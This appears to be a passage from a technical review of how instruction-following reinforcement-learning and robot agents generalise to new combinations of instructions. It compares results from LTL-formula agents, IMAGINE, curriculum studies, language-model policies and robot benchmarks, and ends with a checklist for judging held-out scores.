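*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, an agent that follows a long formula one step at a time. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a map of the stages of the task, and uses it to work out what the agent should reach next and what it should avoid. The agent trains only on these single steps, so it has practised every kind of step that a long instruction contains. Where the sensors allow it, the program also reduces the agent's observations to "things to reach" and "things to avoid", so the policy does not have to learn about each colour separately.

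GenZ-LTL's average success rates were between 95% and 99% on four groups of formulas not used in its training, in a grid of letters and a world of coloured zones. The agent from *DeepLTL* (2024), which takes a whole sequence of steps as input, averaged between 76% and 91%, and did worse on formulas with longer sequences than those in its training. GenZ-LTL also kept a high success rate on chains of up to 12 steps.

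GenZ-LTL can give up on a step that turns out to be impossible. One instruction was to avoid yellow until reaching either a zone that was both blue and green or a magenta zone. No blue and green zones overlapped, but they were closer than the magenta ones, so the agent usually tried them first. After spending too long on this, it switched to magenta, while the other agents got stuck.

Working on one step at a time fails when an early choice affects a later step. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, tested this in a world where all the green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. If an instruction says to reach purple or blue and then green, the agent has to choose blue, even if purple is closer. Their own agent, StructLTL, gives most weight to the current step but also takes the later ones into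 account. The table shows success rates on the three tasks that required looking ahead:

| Agent | Input | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | Current and later steps | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| DeepLTL | Current and later steps | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| GenZ-LTL | Current step only | 49% | 65% | 51% |

On the five other tasks of this kind in the same world, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL both succeeded at least 92% of the time, and GenZ-LTL usually needed fewer steps. Looking ahead therefore matters mainly when the steps of an instruction interfere with each other. In those cases, the independence formula is also no longer a useful guide.

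An agent that looks ahead has to handle longer sequences than those it trained on. StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps, and Jackermeier and colleagues tested it on up to 12. Its success rate fell as the sequences grew longer, but it stayed high and above the other agents' rates.

In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) limit the computation that complicated formulas require by building the automaton piece by piece while the agent acts. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) add adjustable quantities to the instructions and test their agent on robot manipulation and on flying several drones.

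### Recognising the steps

StructLTL and GenZ-LTL both rely on a program that reports which facts are true at each moment, such as "the agent is in a green zone". A robot with only a camera has no such program. Pannacci and colleagues trained an agent to infer these facts from images and the final reward. For each image, a network predicts which symbol applies, such as "egg" or "lava". The formula then determines what reward that sequence of symbols should have earned, and training adjusts the predictions until this reward matches the real one.

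Having many different instructions helped, because the results of one task may clarify a symbol left ambiguous by another. The agent did almost as well as one with the correct symbols, both on the instructions it had practised and on new ones. The method assumes that exactly one symbol applies at a time, so an agent that can hold a crate while standing in a particular region would need a separate symbol for each combination.

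All of these agents receive their instructions as formulas, so an agent whose goals are sentences would also need a translator. CERLLA used GPT-4 to translate "and", "or" and "not". Mistakes in translating order are harder to detect from the agent's results. If the translator dropped the order from "go to the stone, then go to the tree", an agent that happened to go to the stone first would still succeed.

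## Testing the agent on new instructions

An agent that carries out "grasp red tree" may understand the words, or it may have practised that exact sentence thousands of times. To find out which, developers keep some instructions out of training and use them only for testing. The fairest test combines words the agent already knows from other sentences, so if the agent fails, the likely cause is the new combination rather than a gap in its vocabulary.

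It is harder to tell whether an instruction is new to an autotelic agent, because the agent chooses which goals to practise. An experimenter can stop a social partner from ever using "grow green tree" in its descriptions, but IMAGINE can compose that sentence itself and practise it. The agent may therefore have already practised some of the held-out instructions it is tested on.

### Choosing what to hold out

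The simplest method is to hold out a random part of the task list, as the CERLLA experiments did. A random split can leave close relatives of a test sentence in training, though. Colas and colleagues instead removed whole pairings of words. The partner never describes anything as a red tree, for example, but it describes other red things and trees of other colours. This left 64 of Playground's 256 achievable goals for testing, in five types:

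| Type | Example | What the agent knows from other sentences | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New colour for an object | "grasp red tree" | Red things, and trees of other colours | 4 |
| 2. Unknown object word | "grasp any flower" | Only the verbs and colours | 8 |
| 3. New verb for a category | "grasp any animal" | Growing animals, and grasping other categories | 4 |
| 4. New verb for an object | "grasp any fly" | Growing flies, and grasping other objects | 4 |
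| 5. Verb that works differently | "grow any plant" | Growing animals, and grasping plants | 44 |

The second type breaks the rule that every word should be familiar, because no training sentence contains "flower". The agent has the colour as a clue in "grasp red flower", but it could succeed at "grasp any flower" only by elimination, picking the one object for which it has no word.

The fifth type, which is mostly about growing plants, makes up 44 of the 64 test goals (69%). Four of the 44 concern living things in general, so the agent can also achieve them by growing an animal. These counts come from the paper's list of goals. Its text instead gives 48 goals for plants and four for flowers, apparently because "grow red flower" and its three variants fit both types. On either count, an average over all 64 goals mostly measures how well the agent grows plants. Averaging within each type first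 would give the other four types more influence.

The objects in the test scene matter as much as the instruction. For "grasp red tree", the partner provides a red tree and two random objects. If the partner picks those two uniformly from Playground's 32 types, the chance that either is a tree of another colour is about 4%. An agent that ignored colour would succeed about 98% of the time, so success on this goal is weak evidence that the agent combined "red" with "tree". A stricter scene would add a green tree and a red chair.

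In *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments* (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025), an agent walks through a room with four possible targets. When the instruction is to find many red cylinders, the three wrong targets might be a few red cylinders, many blue cubes and a single green prism. An agent that understands only part of the instruction will often choose a wrong one.

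### IMAGINE's scores

Colas and colleagues measured each agent's success over 30 episodes per goal and averaged the results over ten agents. They also tested a policy that reads the whole scene at once instead of handling each object separately:

| Policy | Training goals | Held-out goals, with imagined goals | Held-out goals, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object by object | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Whole scene at once | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

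The score of 0.95 requires some generalisation, since each episode has a new scene, but the sentences are familiar. On held-out goals, imagining goals raised the object-by-object policy's success by 25 percentage points, far more than chance variation between agents would explain. Agents improved significantly whether they began imagining goals early (after 6,000 episodes) or halfway through training (after 48,000).

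Imagination did not help the other policy. That policy succeeded on only 40% of its training goals, so its low score on new goals is partly due to not having learned many of the parts, and not only to a failure to combine words.

### A policy that handles one object at a time

Like IMAGINE's reward function, the object-by-object policy uses a mask, β<sup>g</sup>, to block out details that do not matter for the goal in each object's list of features, *s<sub>i</sub>*. The remaining steps differ, because the policy has to produce a movement instead of a yes or no:

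1. **Process and add.** One shared network turns each masked list into a new list of numbers, and the policy adds up the lists for all the objects.
2. **Act.** A final network turns the sum into the agent's three action numbers.

As a formula, with three objects in the scene:

$$\pi(s, g) = \mathrm{NN}_{\text{act}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{NN}_{\text{obj}}(s_i \odot \beta^g)\right)$$

Addition gives the same result in any order, so the policy responds the same way whether the red tree comes first or third in its input. The whole-scene policy has separate weights for each input position, so it has to learn about trees separately for each one.

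The advantage probably comes from the shared network, since the mask alone does not explain it. The whole-scene policy had a mask too, and in preliminary experiments it did about as well when the researchers removed the mask and appended the encoded goal to the scene instead.

This design needs the scene as a list of separate objects, each described by the same kinds of features. An agent with a camera would first have to find the objects in the image. Instructions about how objects relate, such as "grasp the cat left of the chair", would also be harder, because the shared network processes each object without information about the others. Colas and colleagues left such instructions to later work.

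### Which new goals worked without practice

A zero-shot test uses instructions the agent has never practised. Before the agents began to imagine goals, they did very well on new colours for objects and new verbs for categories and objects. They succeeded on about half of the plant goals and failed on the flower goals. An unknown word seemed to disturb the agent's behaviour even when the rest of the sentence was familiar.

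These results explain the average almost exactly. Suppose an agent always succeeds on the 12 goals of types 1, 3 and 4, never on the eight flower goals, and half the time on the 44 plant goals. Its average is then

$$\frac{12 \times 1 + 8 \times 0 + 44 \times 0.5}{64} \approx 0.53$$

Without imagination, the agent scored 0.51. If nothing else changed, it could reach 0.76 by raising its success on plants from 50% to about 83%. Most of the gain from imagination could therefore come from a single skill, growing plants.

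### Learning that plants need water

Agents that have heard only about growing animals have no way to know that plants grow only with water. Animals grow with food or water, so when these agents first try to grow a plant, they bring it food or water about equally often. Colas and colleagues therefore put the maximum zero-shot success rate on these goals at about 50%.

Once an agent can imagine goals, it starts to set itself ones like "grow green tree". Its own reward function checks whether the tree has grown, and only water makes the tree grow, so over many attempts the agent learns to bring water more often. Colas and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation.

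The agent has practised these sentences by the end of training, so its success on them is no longer zero-shot. The zero-shot score is 0.51, and the score of 0.76 comes after practice without outside feedback. The second result is arguably more useful to a builder, since the agent corrected a mistaken guess by itself, but it does not show that the agent understood the sentences correctly the first time.

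A control experiment tested whether the improvement extended to sentences the agent had not practised. It used the low-coverage agents, each of which lacked a random half of the imagined goals. Success on plant goals that an agent had never imagined did not differ significantly from success on those it had imagined. On both kinds of goal, these agents did significantly better than agents without imagination.

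This result is zero-shot for sentences that the agent never imagined. But it may not require much generalisation, because an agent can learn about many plants from one sentence. While practising "grow any plant", it may water a red cactus without ever using the goal "grow red cactus". The control shows that practising one sentence helps with others that call for the same behaviour. Combinations that need a new behaviour are a harder test.

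### Teaching single words before combinations

An agent that has learned every colour and every shape may still fail to immediately find an object that combines them in a new way. Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, tested this in a simulated room with four objects. Five colours and five shapes form 25 pairs. The agents practised 20 of them, and the researchers held out the other five: red capsule, green cube, blue cylinder, yellow prism and black sphere.

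One group of agents learned pairs from the beginning. Another first learned from one-word instructions such as "black" or "cube", in scenes that also left out the five test pairs. An agent passed when its average reward over 100 episodes reached 9, where reaching the right object earned 10 and mistakes cost points. These are averages for three agents in each group:

| Training | Episodes of pairs to pass on practised pairs | Episodes of pairs to pass on new pairs |
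|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the beginning | 67,400 | 94,800 |
| Single words first | 600 | 5,500 |

The agents that learned single words first needed about 173,500 episodes in total, nearly twice as many as the other agents. The table leaves out the 168,000 episodes they spent learning those words. Single words were harder to learn because an agent told to find something black has to ignore its shape. Learning single words also taught the agents to move around the room, so they learned faster later partly because they navigated better.

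The two columns show that agents that had learned every word passed on the practised pairs after 600 episodes but needed about 4,900 more to pass on the new ones. Knowing the words made new combinations much easier to learn, but the agents could not follow them straight away. Receiving colour and shape as two separate inputs also helped the agents, because they never had to divide up a sentence.

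Agents that had practised both single words and pairs could follow longer instructions, such as "red sphere cylinder", without further training, but agents that had practised only one of these could not. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues used a text encoder already trained on images and captions, and the agent could then find objects in five colours that it had never practised. This suggests that failures like IMAGINE's with "flower" could be avoided by using a language encoder already trained on words that the agent has not practised.

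The 2025 study by Lin and colleagues used harder words. Its agents learned eight determiners, such as "few" and "those", and eight prepositions, such as "above" and "between". Some learned all eight at once, and others started with two or four easier ones. Training stopped when an agent succeeded in 80% of episodes, and the researchers then tested it on held-out instructions:

| Words | Order of learning | Training episodes | Success on held-out instructions |
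|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners | All eight at once | 0.87 million | 77.5% |
| Determiners | Four, then eight | 0.77 million | 79.0% |
| Prepositions | All eight at once | Over 3.5 million, without reaching 80% | 24.8% |
| Prepositions | Two, four, then eight | 2.18 million | 76.4% |

Agents that reached 80% in training scored at most four percentage points lower on new instructions. The agents in the third row did no better than guessing among four targets, but they had not learned the training instructions either. The paper concludes that agents cannot generalise unless they start with easier words. Its results support this only for prepositions, since agents that learned all eight determiners at once did about as well as those that started with easier ones.

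Lin and colleagues then combined both kinds of word, as in "a black cube above many red prisms", which gives 160,000 possible instructions. After 100,000 more episodes with these longer instructions, agents that had already learned prepositions succeeded 53% of the time. They learned quickly from a small sample of the possible instructions, but this was not zero-shot generalization.

### Language models trained as policies

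A pretrained language model has a much larger vocabulary than any of these agents, so a policy built on one might handle new instructions better. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called GLAM. They trained a 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 to act in a text version of BabyAI. The model receives the goal and a description such as "You see a yellow box 2 steps left", then chooses one of six actions, such as "go forward".

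After 1.5 million steps on a mixture of tasks, the researchers changed one thing at a time, with two training runs for each test:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New object names, such as "tree" | No loss |
| Invented names, such as "faze dax" | Success fell by 13% |
| New words for the actions, such as "move ahead" | Success fell by 87%, to 0.12 |
| New combination: "pick up A then pick up B" | Success of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for random actions |
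| Everything in French, on "go to" tasks only | Success of 0.02, compared with 0.30 for random actions |

The text-world agent could find a "faze dax" and IMAGINE failed with "flower", but the two tests are very different. In the text world, the invented name appears in both the goal and the description of the scene, so the agent only has to match the words and follow the directions. IMAGINE receives an object's features but not its name, so it has to learn which features the word refers to.

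Before the test on "pick up A then pick up B", the agent had mastered picking up objects but not doing tasks in a stated order. The only training tasks with "then" and "after" were "pick up A then go to B" and "go to B after pick up A", and it had mastered neither. Its poor result on the new instruction is therefore not evidence that it cannot combine skills it has mastered.

The French and action-word results show how narrow the learning was. Flan-T5 had learned some French before it was trained as an agent and could translate simple sentences, yet in the French test the trained agent did worse than one that moved at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) found that success also dropped sharply when the same information appeared in a new prompt format. The prompt is the text that presents the goal, the scene and the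 possible actions. The researchers reduced the problem by also training the model to represent different versions of a prompt in similar ways.

Later work with this kind of agent did not always test it on new instructions. Gaven and colleagues, who added relabelling to the method, drew their training goals from every task in their version of Playground, so their success rates measure how well the agent learned instructions it had practised. HERAKLES did better with new instructions when its language model could choose among familiar skills. For example, it collected four pieces of wood after practising with one.

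### Two tasks in one prompt

Robot studies from 2026 test combinations of whole tasks. Most use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, their own and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025), on two tasks, with 30 demonstrations per task. One task is to put objects into a storage box and close it, and the other is to put a named object on a plate.

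The researchers then gave the robot both tasks in a single prompt, using only objects from the demonstrations. The prediction in the table multiplies the success rates on the two tasks, as if they were independent:

| Policy | Storage box | Plate | Predicted for both | Both in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 16 of 20 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0 of 20 |
| APT | 17 of 20 | 29 of 30 | 82% | 13 of 20 |

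π0.5 could do both tasks in a row when it received them as separate prompts, even with unfamiliar wording. With a single prompt, all 20 of its failures involved the language. In 12 it carried out the wrong task or switched at the wrong time, and in eight it chose the wrong object or place. It often put the objects for both tasks into the storage box and stopped. This experiment used only two tasks, but a policy that truly had a 72% chance of success would almost never fail 20 times in a row.

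Xu and colleagues trace such failures to the training data. A robot recording contains many images but only one instruction, which is often easy to guess from the images. If the camera shows a drawer, for example, the task is probably to open or close it. A policy can then learn to act on the image and largely ignore the words. To prevent this, APT first trains the movement-producing part of the model without any language, then adds the instructions in a second stage.

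The same shortcut can produce very high scores on a poorly designed test. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time and its predecessor, π0, 94.2%. A stricter version, LIBERO-PRO, keeps the scene but names a different object in the instruction. On this version, π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in each of four groups of tasks, and π0 never succeeded. The best version of APT reduced the problem, succeeding between 12% and 62% of the time.

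### When one task changes the start of the next

An agent can read an instruction correctly and still fail to carry it out. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first took a model that knew the single tasks and trained it on a limited set of combinations. The model completed the tasks in the right order for 40.0% of the combinations it had practised, 15.0% of new combinations that partly overlapped with those, and 4.4% of combinations with no overlap.

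The researchers then tested the robot without requiring it to interpret a combined instruction. In their simulated benchmark, RoboCombine, they gave it one familiar instruction at a time and switched to the second at the correct moment. The models had trained on 50 single tasks, and the test used 19 new pairs with 20 attempts at each. Even with this help, the best of four models completed only 19.7% of attempts, and the others completed between 1.6% and 6.1%.

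The second task often failed because it began in an unfamiliar situation. During training, each task started with the arm in a standard position and the objects in a typical arrangement. In a combination, the second task starts wherever the first one ended. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the starting positions, while still giving the robot the right instruction at the right time:

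| Change | Success on both tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Random changes to the starting positions in training | 4.2% |
| Arm returned to its standard position between tasks | 9.5% |
| Training from positions near the end of other successful attempts | 18.2% |

Returning the arm to its usual position helped only partly, because the objects stayed where the first task had left them. Practicing from realistic end positions helped most, but the robot still failed more than four times out of five. This method needs no demonstrations of combined tasks, so a builder can use it without knowing which combinations people will request.

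On a real robot, sending one instruction at a time worked much better. Over 13 combinations of two to five tasks, the robot's average progress was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for a policy trained on whole combinations. These figures include partial credit, so they are not success rates, and they are based on only five attempts per combination. Together with the results for π0.5, they suggest that the effect of the starting position depends heavily on the tasks and the robot.

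*ATOM-Bench* (2026) also found, using real robots, that policies with strong single skills did not reliably succeed at combinations. Five policies were trained on 30 single tasks and then tested on 24 new combinations, with 2,700 attempts overall. They learned to follow simple instructions but had trouble with precise movements, counting and choosing objects by logical conditions. A separate score measures the share of failures that come from combining skills rather than from weak skills.

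### Counting only combinations whose parts the agent knows

A more direct way to separate these causes is to test each part of an instruction on its own first. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) did this in *One Word, Different Action* with language models that choose actions for a robot. The models read a text description of one of 85 fixed situations, recorded with a real robot, and pick from a list of possible actions. An instruction might tell the model to inspect exactly two objects but not a third. Liu and colleagues tested each of these conditions separately, then together.

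Their conditional score covers only the combinations for which a model got every part right:

| Model | Single conditions | All combinations | Combinations with every part correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 99.4% | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.8% | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.4% | 64.5% | 100% |

Three of the models failed some combinations even though they had got all the parts right. Qwen2.5 7B has a perfect conditional score because whenever it failed a combination, it had also failed at least one of the parts, and the score leaves such combinations out. Since this removes the tasks that a weak model finds hard, the perfect score does not make Qwen2.5 7B the best model at combining conditions. It had the lowest score over all combinations, and it was right only 5% of the time on those that excluded one object and forbade another.

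GLM-5's two scores for combinations are difficult to reconcile. The model got about 21 of the benchmark's 408 combined instructions wrong. If the conditional score counted each combined instruction separately, 81.8% would mean that at most about 115 of them qualified. That seems too few, since the model was right on 99.4% of single conditions. The conditional score may instead count groups of four related instructions, so that one mistake makes a whole group fail. Subtracting one column from another is therefore risky.

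Liu and colleagues also changed the wording of each instruction in two ways. One change kept the meaning and the correct action, and the other changed both. A model passed only if it responded correctly to both the original instruction and the changed one. All four models did better when the meaning stayed the same, scoring 66% to 96%, compared with 47% to 84% when it changed. Testing only the changes that kept the meaning would therefore have overestimated how well these models attend to the words.

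The models in this benchmark choose from a list instead of moving a robot, so they don't face unfamiliar starting positions. They still make mistakes when conditions combine. However, three of the four are small models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

### What tests of instructed agents leave open

Only IMAGINE set its own goals in these tests. For the other agents, researchers chose the tasks and supplied the rewards or demonstrations. The results are still relevant to autotelic agents, which also use a goal-conditioned policy and could ignore part of an instruction or fail from an unfamiliar starting position. But the results cannot show whether an agent that chooses what to practice would combine tasks better or worse.

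Either outcome is plausible. An agent that moves directly from one goal to the next, as the ScienceWorld agent sometimes does, practises starting from where its earlier goals left it. This might help with the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. IMAGINE gets no such practice, because it starts every episode in a new scene with its body in the centre. But an agent that chooses its own goals may neglect a skill that a later instruction requires, whereas a researcher can make sure that an instructed agent has practised every skill it will need.

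### Checks before trusting a held-out score

| A score can mislead when | What to check |
|---|---|
| The agent invented the test sentence and practised it | Record every goal it pursued or used in relabelling, and score unpractised sentences separately |
| One type of instruction fills most of the test | Give a score for each type |
| A word is new as well as the combination | Look for every test word in the training sentences |
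| The agent never learned one of the parts | Test each part on the same trained agent |
| The scene gives away the task | Keep the scene and change the instruction |
| Understanding half of the instruction is enough | Add objects that match only part of it |
| The score covers only combinations whose parts the agent passed | Report how many qualified, along with the score for all combinations |
| Every part was tested from a fresh start | Test the second task from where the first one ends |
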